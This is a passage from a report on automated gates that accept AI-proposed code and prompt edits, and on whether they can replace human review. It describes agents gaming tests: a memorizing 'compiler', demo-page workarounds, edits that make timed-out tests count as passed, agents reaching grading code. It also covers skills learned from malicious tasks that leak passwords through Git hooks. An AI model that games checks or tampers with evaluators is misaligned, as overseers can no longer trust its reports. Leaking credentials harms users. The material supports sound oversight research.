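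- The tasks no longer resemble use. An edit adds detailed notes on the invoice module, where most of the old bugs were. The firm has since replaced that module, and the notes now send the agent to the wrong files.
- The proposer can influence the evaluator. An edit to the control code changes a settings file that the gate's test runner also reads, and the runner starts counting tests that time out as passed.

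More tasks of the same kind would expose none of these. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the measured gain, $\Delta_{\text{score}}$ the gain the gate would measure with an unlimited supply of such tasks, and $\Delta_{\text{goal}}$ the improvement in what the firm cares about, expressed on the same scale. Then

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta_{\text{goal}} = (\hat\Delta - \Delta_{\text{score}}) + (\Delta_{\text{score}} - \Delta_{\text{goal}}).$$

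The first bracket is luck, which shrinks as the firm adds tasks, but the second doesn't depend on the number of tasks. With a thousand more crash reports, the firm would learn precisely how often the agent's repairs prevent crashes, but it would still learn nothing about whether the invoices are right. A stricter statistical test doesn't help either. It would pass these edits more reliably, because their gains in score are real.

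### Automatic program repair

Researchers in automatic program repair had trouble with weak tests long before language models could write patches. GenProg, the best-known early system, took a buggy C program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program failed. It made patches by deleting statements or copying in statements from elsewhere in the program, recombined the patches that passed the most tests, and stopped when one passed them all. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

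Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) went back over those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

| GenProg's results | Bugs |
|---|---|
| In the benchmark | 105 |
| Reported as fixed | 55 |
| Patched program gives the right output on the test inputs | 18 |
| Patch is correct | 2 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from faulty test scripts, some of which ignored what the program printed and checked only that it ended without reporting an error. The drop from 18 to 2 came from tests that exercised too little of the program. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Some patches removed important checks or introduced new buffer overflows, a common security hole.

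Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the bugs, and three of its patches were correct. Both figures were higher than GenProg's. An earlier study had found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort, which is less surprising given that most of GenProg's patches deleted code.

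When Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. The better tests stopped the false promotions, but GenProg could rarely write a correct patch. Prophet, a later system that learned from patches by human developers, correctly fixed 14 of the same 105 bugs.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using 998 buggy versions of small programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote the first from the specification, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the second by analysing a correct solution. The researchers let GenProg use the first suite and scored its patches on the second. The median patch passed every instructor test that GenProg had used but only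 75% of the second suite, where the mean was 68.7%. Another repair tool, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median.

If a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, a patch from either tool was more likely to break behaviour covered by the second suite than to fix it. Gates are usually used in this situation, because the incumbent already works on many tasks. Students who fixed their own programs also overfitted to the instructor's tests, at least as badly as the tools did.

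Smith and colleagues also varied how many of the instructor's tests the tools could use, from a quarter to all of them, and patches improved as the number rose. This is consistent with the argument above, because each extra test checked something new about the same program. Adding another bug report with an equally thin test means checking one more repair, but no repair gets checked more thoroughly.

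### Coding agents that pass visible tests

Coding agents write far better patches than GenProg did, but weak tests still let wrong ones through. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. When they strengthened the tests for half of the tasks, 2,184 of the patches (19.8%) failed. The survey *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites a similar finding, in which 29.6% of passing fixes were wrong or broke something else.

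In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text, so a correct patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five wrong patches left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail for anyone whose settings gave the password as a number.

Wrong patches were more common for some agents than for others, and this changed their ranking. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% with the stronger tests, while the second agent's fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, so a gate comparing the two on the official tests would have chosen the worse one.

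The 19.8% figure depends partly on language models, which wrote the new tests and judged which trial patches were really wrong. Yu and colleagues took care not to reject correct solutions that differed from the official one. They also found about as many tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had solved only 45.9% of tasks, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests.

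Tests that a model writes during the work are even weaker evidence. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), one system wrote patches and another wrote tests from the bug reports. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests or the project's existing ones. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the patches that passed the generated tests failed the others.

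*FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents that extend a program in stages and usually run their own tests before finishing each one. Of the stages that ended with these tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests. Because some stages are easier than others, a fairer comparison uses 161 groups of attempts at the same stage in which the agents' own tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed. In these groups, attempts passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed, so an agent's own passing tests gave a gate almost no information. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that passed the agents' own tests also passed the hidden tests, because agents rarely noticed their earlier mistakes.

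Tests can also miss how features work together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. The hidden tests combined features that the specification already required, for example in a query that joins and groups. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores were 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. Gaps were usually larger for bigger systems. The worst gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

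Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which means raising a measure without achieving its purpose. One agent certainly did that by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs instead of compiling anything. But an agent that tried and failed to make the parts work together would show the same gap, and such failures could also explain why weaker models have larger gaps. The cause matters little for a gate, since the visible score is equally misleading either way.

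The same experiment included an outer loop modelled on *autoresearch*, which keeps the version with the best visible score. With the agent Codex, this loop produced the largest gap of the three search methods. With another agent, OpenCode, it achieved a higher hidden score than a more elaborate tree search. Keeping the version with the best visible score can therefore preserve either a sound design or a brittle one, and the visible tests don't show which.

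### Requirements that no test covers

Even a test suite without mistakes can miss the main thing a user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. The 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library, since a library does nothing on its own.

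In six runs, agents without access to the tests delivered real libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222, and the other, in which the agent never ran the tests, scored 161. But in seven of the twelve, at least one of the four main functions (such as sorting or selecting rows) worked only because the agent had written it into the demo page, while the library's own version did nothing or didn't exist. One deliverable that scored 221 was a single 1,758-line file with no library.

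The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run with a perfect score, they switched off the library's column-resizing code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run with a working library, the same change made 12 of those tests fail.

The runs with the tests also left out smaller things. All three Claude runs without the tests included the file needed to publish the library and ten or eleven files of the agent's own tests, but none of the six Claude runs with the tests included either, even when the library worked. This is one task and two agents, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, a gate using these 222 tests would have accepted a finished demo page in place of an incomplete library every time.

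The systems in earlier sections have few defences against edits that improve the score but raise costs or weaken security. In Self-Harness, the proposer records the side effects it expects from each edit, but the acceptance rule uses only pass rates. Shao and colleagues rewarded their trained proposer only for the change in the agent's task results, so a valid edit that doubled the agent's running costs would not earn a lower reward for doing so. RRSI requires a larger gain from edits that use more tokens, which addresses cost but not security.

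### Practice Makes Unsafe

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents learn skills from harmful tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project. The user wants the hook to send the project's local settings, which often include passwords, to an outside address, and asks the agent to save this as the standard way of working. The agent turns the episode into a reusable skill. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard hooks in a new project, and the agent follows the skill and sends out the passwords. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

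The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks, or 525 in total. Each sequence starts with three malicious tasks, followed by three harmless ones of a similar kind, and repeats this pattern twice more. After every three tasks, the system uses records of what the agent did to update its skills. The last three tasks are harmless and test the final skills in a new session. Each task runs in a fresh container with a fresh conversation, so only the skills can carry harm from one task to another.

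Four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers tested each agent with five methods of developing skills, including SkillOpt, and also tested Hermes with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. Language models judged whether the agent had completed the useful or harmful objective and whether each skill was unsafe. In a sample of 450 runs, the main judge of harm agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time.

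In all 21 combinations, the agent wrote unsafe skills. In 19, it retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15 it did harm in that session. Compared with agents whose skills never changed, the agent completed more of the harmless learning tasks in 15 combinations, but it also completed more of the malicious ones in 17. A team that measured only the harmless tasks would have seen improvement in most combinations.

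The harm in the new session came from the malicious tasks, not from learning itself. When the researchers replaced those tasks with harmless ones, the average harm rate fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the share of useful tasks completed hardly changed. In a further test of two of the combinations, most of the increase in harm came from the first three malicious tasks.

SkillOpt is the most relevant method here because it has a validation gate. To use it, the researchers had to define success, and they counted a harmless task as successful if the agent completed the useful objective and a malicious task as successful if it completed the harmful one. An edit that made the agent better at leaking passwords could therefore raise the validation score and become part of the permanent skill. The gate would be working as specified, because it is designed only to keep the higher-scoring version.

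The table shows how often the agents completed the harmful objective, out of 225 malicious tasks.

| Agent | Skills never change | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 56.4% |
| Hermes | 43.6% | 66.2% |
| OpenClaw | 44.0% | 52.0% |

The rate rose for three of the four agents. The increase was only six tasks for Claude Code, but 51 for Hermes. These figures don't isolate the gate's effect, because the researchers did not run SkillOpt without it. They also chose the definition of success in order to study this failure. A gate that counted harmful completions as failures would not reward such an edit. But a company that scores its agent on whether it did what the user asked is using the same definition, perhaps without having considered malicious users.

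SkillOpt also did better than most of the other methods in the new session, where the main judge found no harm with any of the four agents. EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of those tasks. With OpenClaw, SkillOpt had written unsafe skills that applied very broadly, but the agent never retrieved them. The results show that SkillOpt's gate can keep a harmful edit, but they don't show that the gate made the agents more dangerous than they would have been without one.

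### Proposers that write their own checks

A proposer has the most influence over its evaluator when it writes the tests itself. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests that scored it. The researchers measured real performance separately, under conditions the model couldn't see, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

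In an experiment with seven models and five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random moves. In Pong, six of the seven final programs lost every point, even though they scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on those tests.

This can happen without cheating. Some models never found a good strategy and wrote tests that a bad one could pass. Others found a good strategy but lost it in later edits, and their tests didn't detect the loss. In the game Breakout, the score of one model's program rose to 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while almost all of the model's own tests kept passing.

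Two simple restrictions on the tests didn't solve the problem. One let the model make its tests stricter but not looser, and the other required a new program to beat a trivial one. With either restriction, four of six models finished with worse Breakout programs than with no restriction.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the gate rejects an edit that does no harm and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts one that does. Then

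$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probability distributions of the evidence for harmless and harmful edits. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the tests come out the same way for both kinds of edit, the distance is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same inequality holds for tests from any other source. A thousand crash tests give the same results for right and wrong invoices, so the distance stays at zero.

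The proposed remedy, SEAL, lets the model keep its own tests but uses a hidden audit to decide which edits to accept. In this report's terms, that makes the audit a selection set. SEAL rejects a candidate only if it scores clearly below the current program, and then restores the old program and tests. The model sees only the verdict. All six models finished with better Breakout programs under SEAL than with no gate.

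The hidden audit accounts for only part of SEAL's gain. In a smaller comparison that gave four models the same number of proposals under each method, the final programs averaged 7.7 points with no gate and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the models' own tests and restored the old version after a rejection reached 13.9. Most of the gain in that comparison came from being able to reject an edit at all, even on poor evidence.

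Many proposers that don't write their own tests can still reach the evaluator. Self-Harness keeps its evaluator fixed and outside the harness that the proposer edits, whereas *autoresearch* relies on a written instruction to protect its evaluator. OpenAI says some of its agents reached private grading code in July 2026.

### What the remedies miss

A gate can measure safety separately and reject any change that fails, however much it improves performance on the main tasks. It catches only the harms it checks for, so it would stop the edit that copies the customer database only if somebody had thought to check for copies. Rare harms also take many tasks to detect. If an agent does no harm on 50 safety tasks, its true rate of harm could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tasks. A gate that tested only the agent's behaviour in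 the new session would have approved SkillOpt's unsafe skills for OpenClaw, because the agent didn't use them there.

Mao and colleagues tried a gentler approach than a veto in their system, SafeEvolve. A second model reads each new skill, rates its risk and marks the unsafe passages. A later step may delete or narrow those passages but may not add anything. The system ranks high-risk skills lower when the agent searches for a skill, and it retires skills that have led to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks. The table gives results for OpenClaw in the new session, averaged over two methods of developing skills.

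| Protection | Tasks with harm | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only signs of usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve prevented most of the harm but reduced the useful work by almost a quarter. SecureClaw came within one task in 150 of SafeEvolve on preventing harm, and agents using it completed far more useful tasks. None of these protections did much to stop agents from completing the malicious tasks themselves. Agents still completed 66% of them under SafeEvolve, compared with 70% without protection.

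Independent test authors help when the proposer and its tests share a mistake. Smith and colleagues found that patches written against the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches written against the generated tests did on the instructor's. An AI agent can also write the independent tests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used 41 programming-contest problems newer than the agent's training data, and 596 attempted solutions that had passed all the public sample tests. The agent's test suites did better than those of five other methods, whatever number of test inputs the researchers allowed.

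A good test author has to accept correct work as well as reject wrong work, and *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures the two separately because success at one doesn't ensure the other. A suite that rejected everything would catch every bad edit. An outside author also has to know the right answer. Tests generated from the old program's behaviour reveal when an edit breaks something that used to work, but they treat the original bug as correct. A second author who works from the same incomplete specification will probably leave out the same requirements. If the firm never wrote down that customer data must stay out of shared folders, neither author is likely to test for it.

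The firm can also replace old tasks with recent ones, which would expose the outdated notes on the invoice module. Public benchmarks change for similar reasons. According to *Agentic Software Engineering*, OpenAI recommended moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro after warning that the older tasks had increasingly appeared in models' training data. New tasks can still have the same weak tests, as Yu and colleagues found for SWE-bench Pro. Even recent tasks come from past work, and the firm's next product may bring different kinds of bugs.

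Finally, the firm can keep the evaluator where the proposer can't change it, for example by running the tests on a separate machine with its own settings. This would stop the edit that makes timed-out tests count as passed, but the score could still measure the wrong thing. In one run under SEAL, the gate accepted a candidate that raised the hidden audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. In the runs that Ma and colleagues studied, hiding the tests' code didn't ensure a working library either.

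## Whether passing the gate can replace human review

A person who read every edit would notice some of the problems that a gate misses. Few teams can keep reading every edit when agents write most of the code, and companies have responded in different ways. *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 500 engineering leaders, 57% of whom still require a person to review every line of AI-generated code. The chief executive of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, told Stokel-Walker that in two years hardly any engineering organization would review code by hand. StrongDM, a security software company, already forbids manual review.

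### Six premises

The argument for adopting an edit unread runs as follows:

1. The tasks represent the work that the system will do.
2. The score captures what matters about that work.
3. The measured gain is real.
4. Nothing that the gate didn't measure got worse.
5. The evaluator is sound.
6. The firm can undo the edit, and its effects, if it turns out to be bad.

Therefore the firm may adopt the edit without reading it.

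A gate's tasks come from past work, and a small difference in later use can reverse the result. The rewritten tool descriptions discussed earlier helped agents that searched for their tools and hurt those that chose from a fixed list. A person may also know things the tasks don't reflect, such as the firm's plan to replace its invoice module. But the firm can act on that knowledge once, by removing the tasks based on old invoice bugs, so that reviewers don't have to remember the plan for each edit. This works only when someone foresees how future work will differ.

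Tests can also accept wrong work. About a fifth of the patches that passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified failed stronger ones. The usual reply is that every failure can become a new test, but that test arrives only after the failure. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Accidentally in Code, 2026) describes a codebase with dozens of automatic rules that each began as a bug or a near miss. Between April and November 2026, merged changes rose from 31 to 931 a month, while urgent fixes to the live software never exceeded eight a month. In November there were four, and only one repaired a defect. But in August, when the platform launched to real users, seven of the eight urgent fixes were for defects.

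Human review is a poor remedy for the luck and repeated use of tasks that inflate a gate's scores. A firm can reduce both effects by using more tasks and replacing old ones, while a reviewer can seldom tell from reading an edit whether it will raise the success rate by two points or lower it. For example, the harness that Wang and colleagues evolved for Terminal-Bench contained rules that looked sensible but left the test score unchanged.

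The objection that nobody can list everything an edit might make worse is harder to answer. Limiting what the agent can access helps more than adding measurements. If the billing agent has no access to the live customer database, no line in its prompt can make it copy the database into a shared folder. But such limits block some useful edits, and an edit that stays within them can still raise costs or leave code that is hard to maintain.

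Keeping the test runner out of the proposer's reach prevents tampering but not mistakes by the evaluator, which are a bigger risk when the evaluator is a language model.

Restoring an old prompt takes seconds, but it doesn't take back a wrong invoice or a leaked password. Somebody also has to notice the problem before restoring the prompt, and in experiments by Mao and colleagues, agents sometimes wrote an unsafe skill long before they did any harm with it.

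None of the six premises is ever certain, and a human reader doesn't make them so. The fair comparison is between the gate alone and the gate with a real, fallible reader. Suppose an accepted edit has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the harm costs $L$, and a reader would notice it with probability $r$. Reading the edit costs $C$. The reader also rejects a good edit, worth $G$, with probability $f$. Reading is then worthwhile if

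$$p\,r\,L > C + (1-p)\,f\,G.$$

The argument for adopting edits without reading them is therefore strongest where $p$ and $L$ are small. It is also stronger if reviewers turn out to have a low $r$ or a high $f$.

### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the fullest attempt to do without human code review. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the company's three-person AI team in July 2025. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. Team members write specifications and describe how customers will use the software. Agents then write, run and revise the program until it meets those descriptions.

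McCarthy says the no-hands rule began as a hunch. Before late 2024, he writes, an agent that worked on a program long enough accumulated misunderstandings and incompatible parts until the program collapsed. With a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in October 2024, long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". The team still made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite any test stored alongside the code.

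The team therefore replaced most tests with *scenarios*, which describe a user's task from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, and McCarthy compares them to a holdout set. Much of the software contains language models, so the same scenario can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A model judges each run, and the team calculates *satisfaction*, the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. If the judge approved 188 of 200 runs, satisfaction would be 94%.

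The software has to work with outside services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack, a workplace chat program. Testing on the real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so agents built working copies of six of them. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that it couldn't safely cause on a live service. StrongDM describes the factory as "what happens when validation replaces code review". McCarthy's broader reason is that he thinks many habits of software development, including code review, date from a time when code was expensive. Engineers could always have built copies like these, for example, but nobody would have paid for them.

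The scenarios therefore work as a selection set. The agents keep revising until the results are good, so the final satisfaction score is probably too high. McCarthy mentions no separate audit set.

Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), he compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but very effective. He was surprised to see the method applied to software that manages users' permissions, since security software is "the last thing you would expect" people to build from unreviewed code. McCarthy suggests a factory should spend at least $1,000 a day on model use per human engineer. Willison finds the approach much less interesting at that price, about $20,000 a month per engineer, and asks how many products could earn enough to cover it.

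Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* is more critical. It argues that when the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, both may miss the same mistake, whereas a human tester brings different assumptions. It also argues that if an access system fails because of code nobody read, it is unclear whether the engineers, the model's supplier or the product's seller should answer for it. A customer told that the product reached a certain satisfaction score has no standard for judging whether that is enough, and the seller's contract probably has the same disclaimers as when people reviewed the code.

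According to the commentary, agents may write better code than people do, but the main risk is that nobody will understand the code well enough to fix it when it fails. StrongDM has not yet reached that point, since it has published one of its programs, and any engineer can read the roughly 32,000 lines of code after a failure. But engineers may lose the skill of reading code if they don't practise it, and understanding has also declined at other companies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team behind that coding agent says nobody keeps a complete picture of its code, about 90% of which Claude writes.

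McCarthy gives no figures for defects, security flaws, outages or customer complaints, with or without human review. He also doesn't report how often the judge agrees with real users, or how often code that works with a copy of a service fails with the real one. StrongDM could test its rule by having people review a random half of its changes without acting on what they found, except in emergencies. If the reviewers had also missed the serious problems that later came to light, the company would have good evidence that it was losing little by skipping human review.

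### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Open-source maintainers decide which changes to accept into a shared program, so their decisions are a natural standard for checking a gate. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people.

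The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the highest rate one could expect and scaled the agents' results accordingly. Even so, about half of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests would not have been accepted. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the tests implied a 50% success rate on bugs that take a person about 50 minutes to fix. Judged by the maintainers, the model reached that rate only on bugs that take about eight minutes. (METR warns that these times are rough.)

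Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A company like StrongDM could dismiss complaints about style if no person will ever read the code, but it could not dismiss the patches that failed to fix the bug. Style may still matter without human readers, because later agents have to read the code and process more tokens for every extra line.

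The study probably makes the agents look worse than they would in practice. They had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

The 68% also matters when deciding whether a human should read the changes at all. If maintainers reject almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, $f$ in the formula is far from zero. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and standards may have changed since the patches were merged, so 32% is probably too high an estimate of $f$ for everyday review. Most of the rejected human patches were also close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to something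 they would merge.

### What human reviewers find

Reviewers miss a lot, even in a short change that they have agreed to read carefully. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code. The code contained an ordinary bug in an unusual case and one of two security flaws. For 80 participants, the flaw was SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into a form. For the other 66, the code accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and a user could exploit this. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code had a security flaw and let those who had missed it look again.

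| Planted problem | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 | 0 | 70 |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

For the unfamiliar flaw, $r$ was only 21%. The participants were volunteers reading code online that they didn't know. A reviewer at work would know the program better but might have less time.

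A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A security checklist didn't significantly improve the result, even one tailored to the flaws in the code.

Everyday review is often much less thorough than in these experiments. At the web hosting company Vercel, people approved over half of the changes to one large codebase without writing a comment, and approved 18% in under five minutes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 196,212 changes at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes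 to review. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, but fewer than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents.

He et al. found that the share of changes engineers later reversed did not rise at the company they studied, and they read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that counting reversals misses many defects and outages, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, so the harm from less thorough review may not have shown up yet.

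Gates and readers are good at different things. The percentages below come from the holiday-code experiment.

| Problem with an edit | Gate | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the success rate by two points | Needs thousands of tasks to detect it | Can rarely tell |
| Breaks behaviour that the tests cover | Usually detects it | Found an ordinary bug 52% of the time |
| Opens a familiar security hole | Detects it only if a test covers it | 65% |
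| Opens an unfamiliar security hole | Detects it only if a test covers it | 21% |
| Works only because of a quirk in the benchmark | Misses it if all the task sets share the quirk | Can often see it in the text |
| Adds duplicated or confusing code | Misses it | Often objects |
| Changes how the test runner counts passes | May score the edit as a gain | Can see it, if the file is part of the edit |

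A gate does better on the first two rows, where the question is how often something works. A human reviewer's main advantage is noticing things that nobody wrote a test for. Reviewers also learn how the program works. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand a change and passed on knowledge to colleagues. A firm that gives up human review has to spread that knowledge another way.

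### Using a model as the reader

A second model can read every edit, and it does well on small programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the programs with planted bugs. They also rejected 14% to 16% of the correct programs, so a gate that followed their verdicts would reject about one good edit in seven.

Realistic patches are harder to review. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku at one setting accepted 28 wrong patches and described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the behaviour in question as something the issue didn't require. A gate that records only "accept" or "reject" would lose these comments, which are the most useful part of such a review and which a person could read in a few seconds.

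AI reviewers also struggle with mistakes that only someone who knows the business would spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on sets of five short functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug, but when spotting the bug took specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate rates. All five reviews of it objected to an assumption about sorting, but missed the wrong method and declared the function correct. Five functions are far too few for a reliable rate, but this failure matches the Stanford commentary's prediction. Using reviewers from a different model family, as JetBrains recommends, may help if the families make different mistakes.

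Giving a human reviewer the model's review doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

### Arrangements between reading everything and reading nothing

A person can approve or reject an edit by looking at the gate's before-and-after results instead of the edit itself. If the edit adds a line telling the billing agent to run the tests, the results would show seven bugs the agent now fixes, four it no longer fixes, and the change in cost. An engineer might open the four failures, see that all of them are tax bugs, and reject the edit. This review takes a few minutes however long the edit is. The reviewer may also notice something odd, such as tests that timed out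 and counted as passes, but can't catch a problem that doesn't show up in the results.

An hour spent reviewing the selection set is more useful than an hour spent reviewing one edit, because it improves the decision on every later edit. Many of GenProg's false repairs passed because the test scripts ignored the program's output, which anyone reading the scripts could have noticed. In the two-person factory, the agent must show that the new test for each change works by breaking its own fix, confirming that the test fails, and restoring the fix. Most of the automatic rules must also be tested to confirm that they can fail. A reviewer of tests still has to think of what is missing, which is harder than spotting a mistake in an existing test.

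Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* gives the most detailed results for having people review only the risky changes. A language model labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, logins, security or data count as high risk and need a person's approval, while an agent approves low-risk changes such as styling and documentation. Two fixed rules override the model. Any change to a hundred or more files counts as high risk, and certain protected files always need a human reviewer.

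Engineers reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that a person reviewed. This shows that few low-risk changes go badly enough to need reversing, whether or not a person reviews them. It doesn't show that skipping review is safer, because the engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and probably chose the ones they were less sure of. Even if review made no difference, both reversals would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

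The method depends on accurate risk labels. Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so the remaining 8% and 7% could go through without human review unless a fixed rule catches them. Even when the label is correct, a reviewer can still approve a bad change. The one change that caused an outage during the experiment was labeled high risk, and a person approved it.

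Reviewers' weekly load fell from 13 changes to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The high-risk label may have helped as much as the extra time, since it prompts reviewers to think about risk, much like the instruction to focus on security in the experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues.

Other companies report similar results with less detail. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at the marketing software company Customer.io, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that an agent approves 19% of the company's changes with no human reviewer, and that engineers reversed 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. The reversal rates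 compare AI and human authors rather than AI and human approvers, and people may keep the harder changes for themselves. Intercom's better argument is that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past.

Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code. People also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky ones. A new AI reviewer first works in "shadow mode", where it comments but a person still decides, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. Clinton says the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past outages of the company's chatbot. The reviewers can look up past incidents, which may inflate that figure, and Anthropic sells the tools.

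A firm can review a random sample of accepted edits to estimate how many have serious problems. If engineers read 300 and find no serious problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted edits have one, provided they would notice every such problem. If they would notice only half, the limit is about 2%.

**Staged rollout and rollback.** After an edit passes the gate, the firm can first release it to a small share of customers and compare them with the rest, then widen the release if nothing goes wrong or restore the old version if something does. Live use also supplies tasks that are both fresh and representative, which no selection set can guarantee. Intercom's engineers have to watch each change go live and be ready to reverse it. In the two-person factory, agents build large features behind a switch that can turn them off, and after each release a person signs in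 and clicks through the product.

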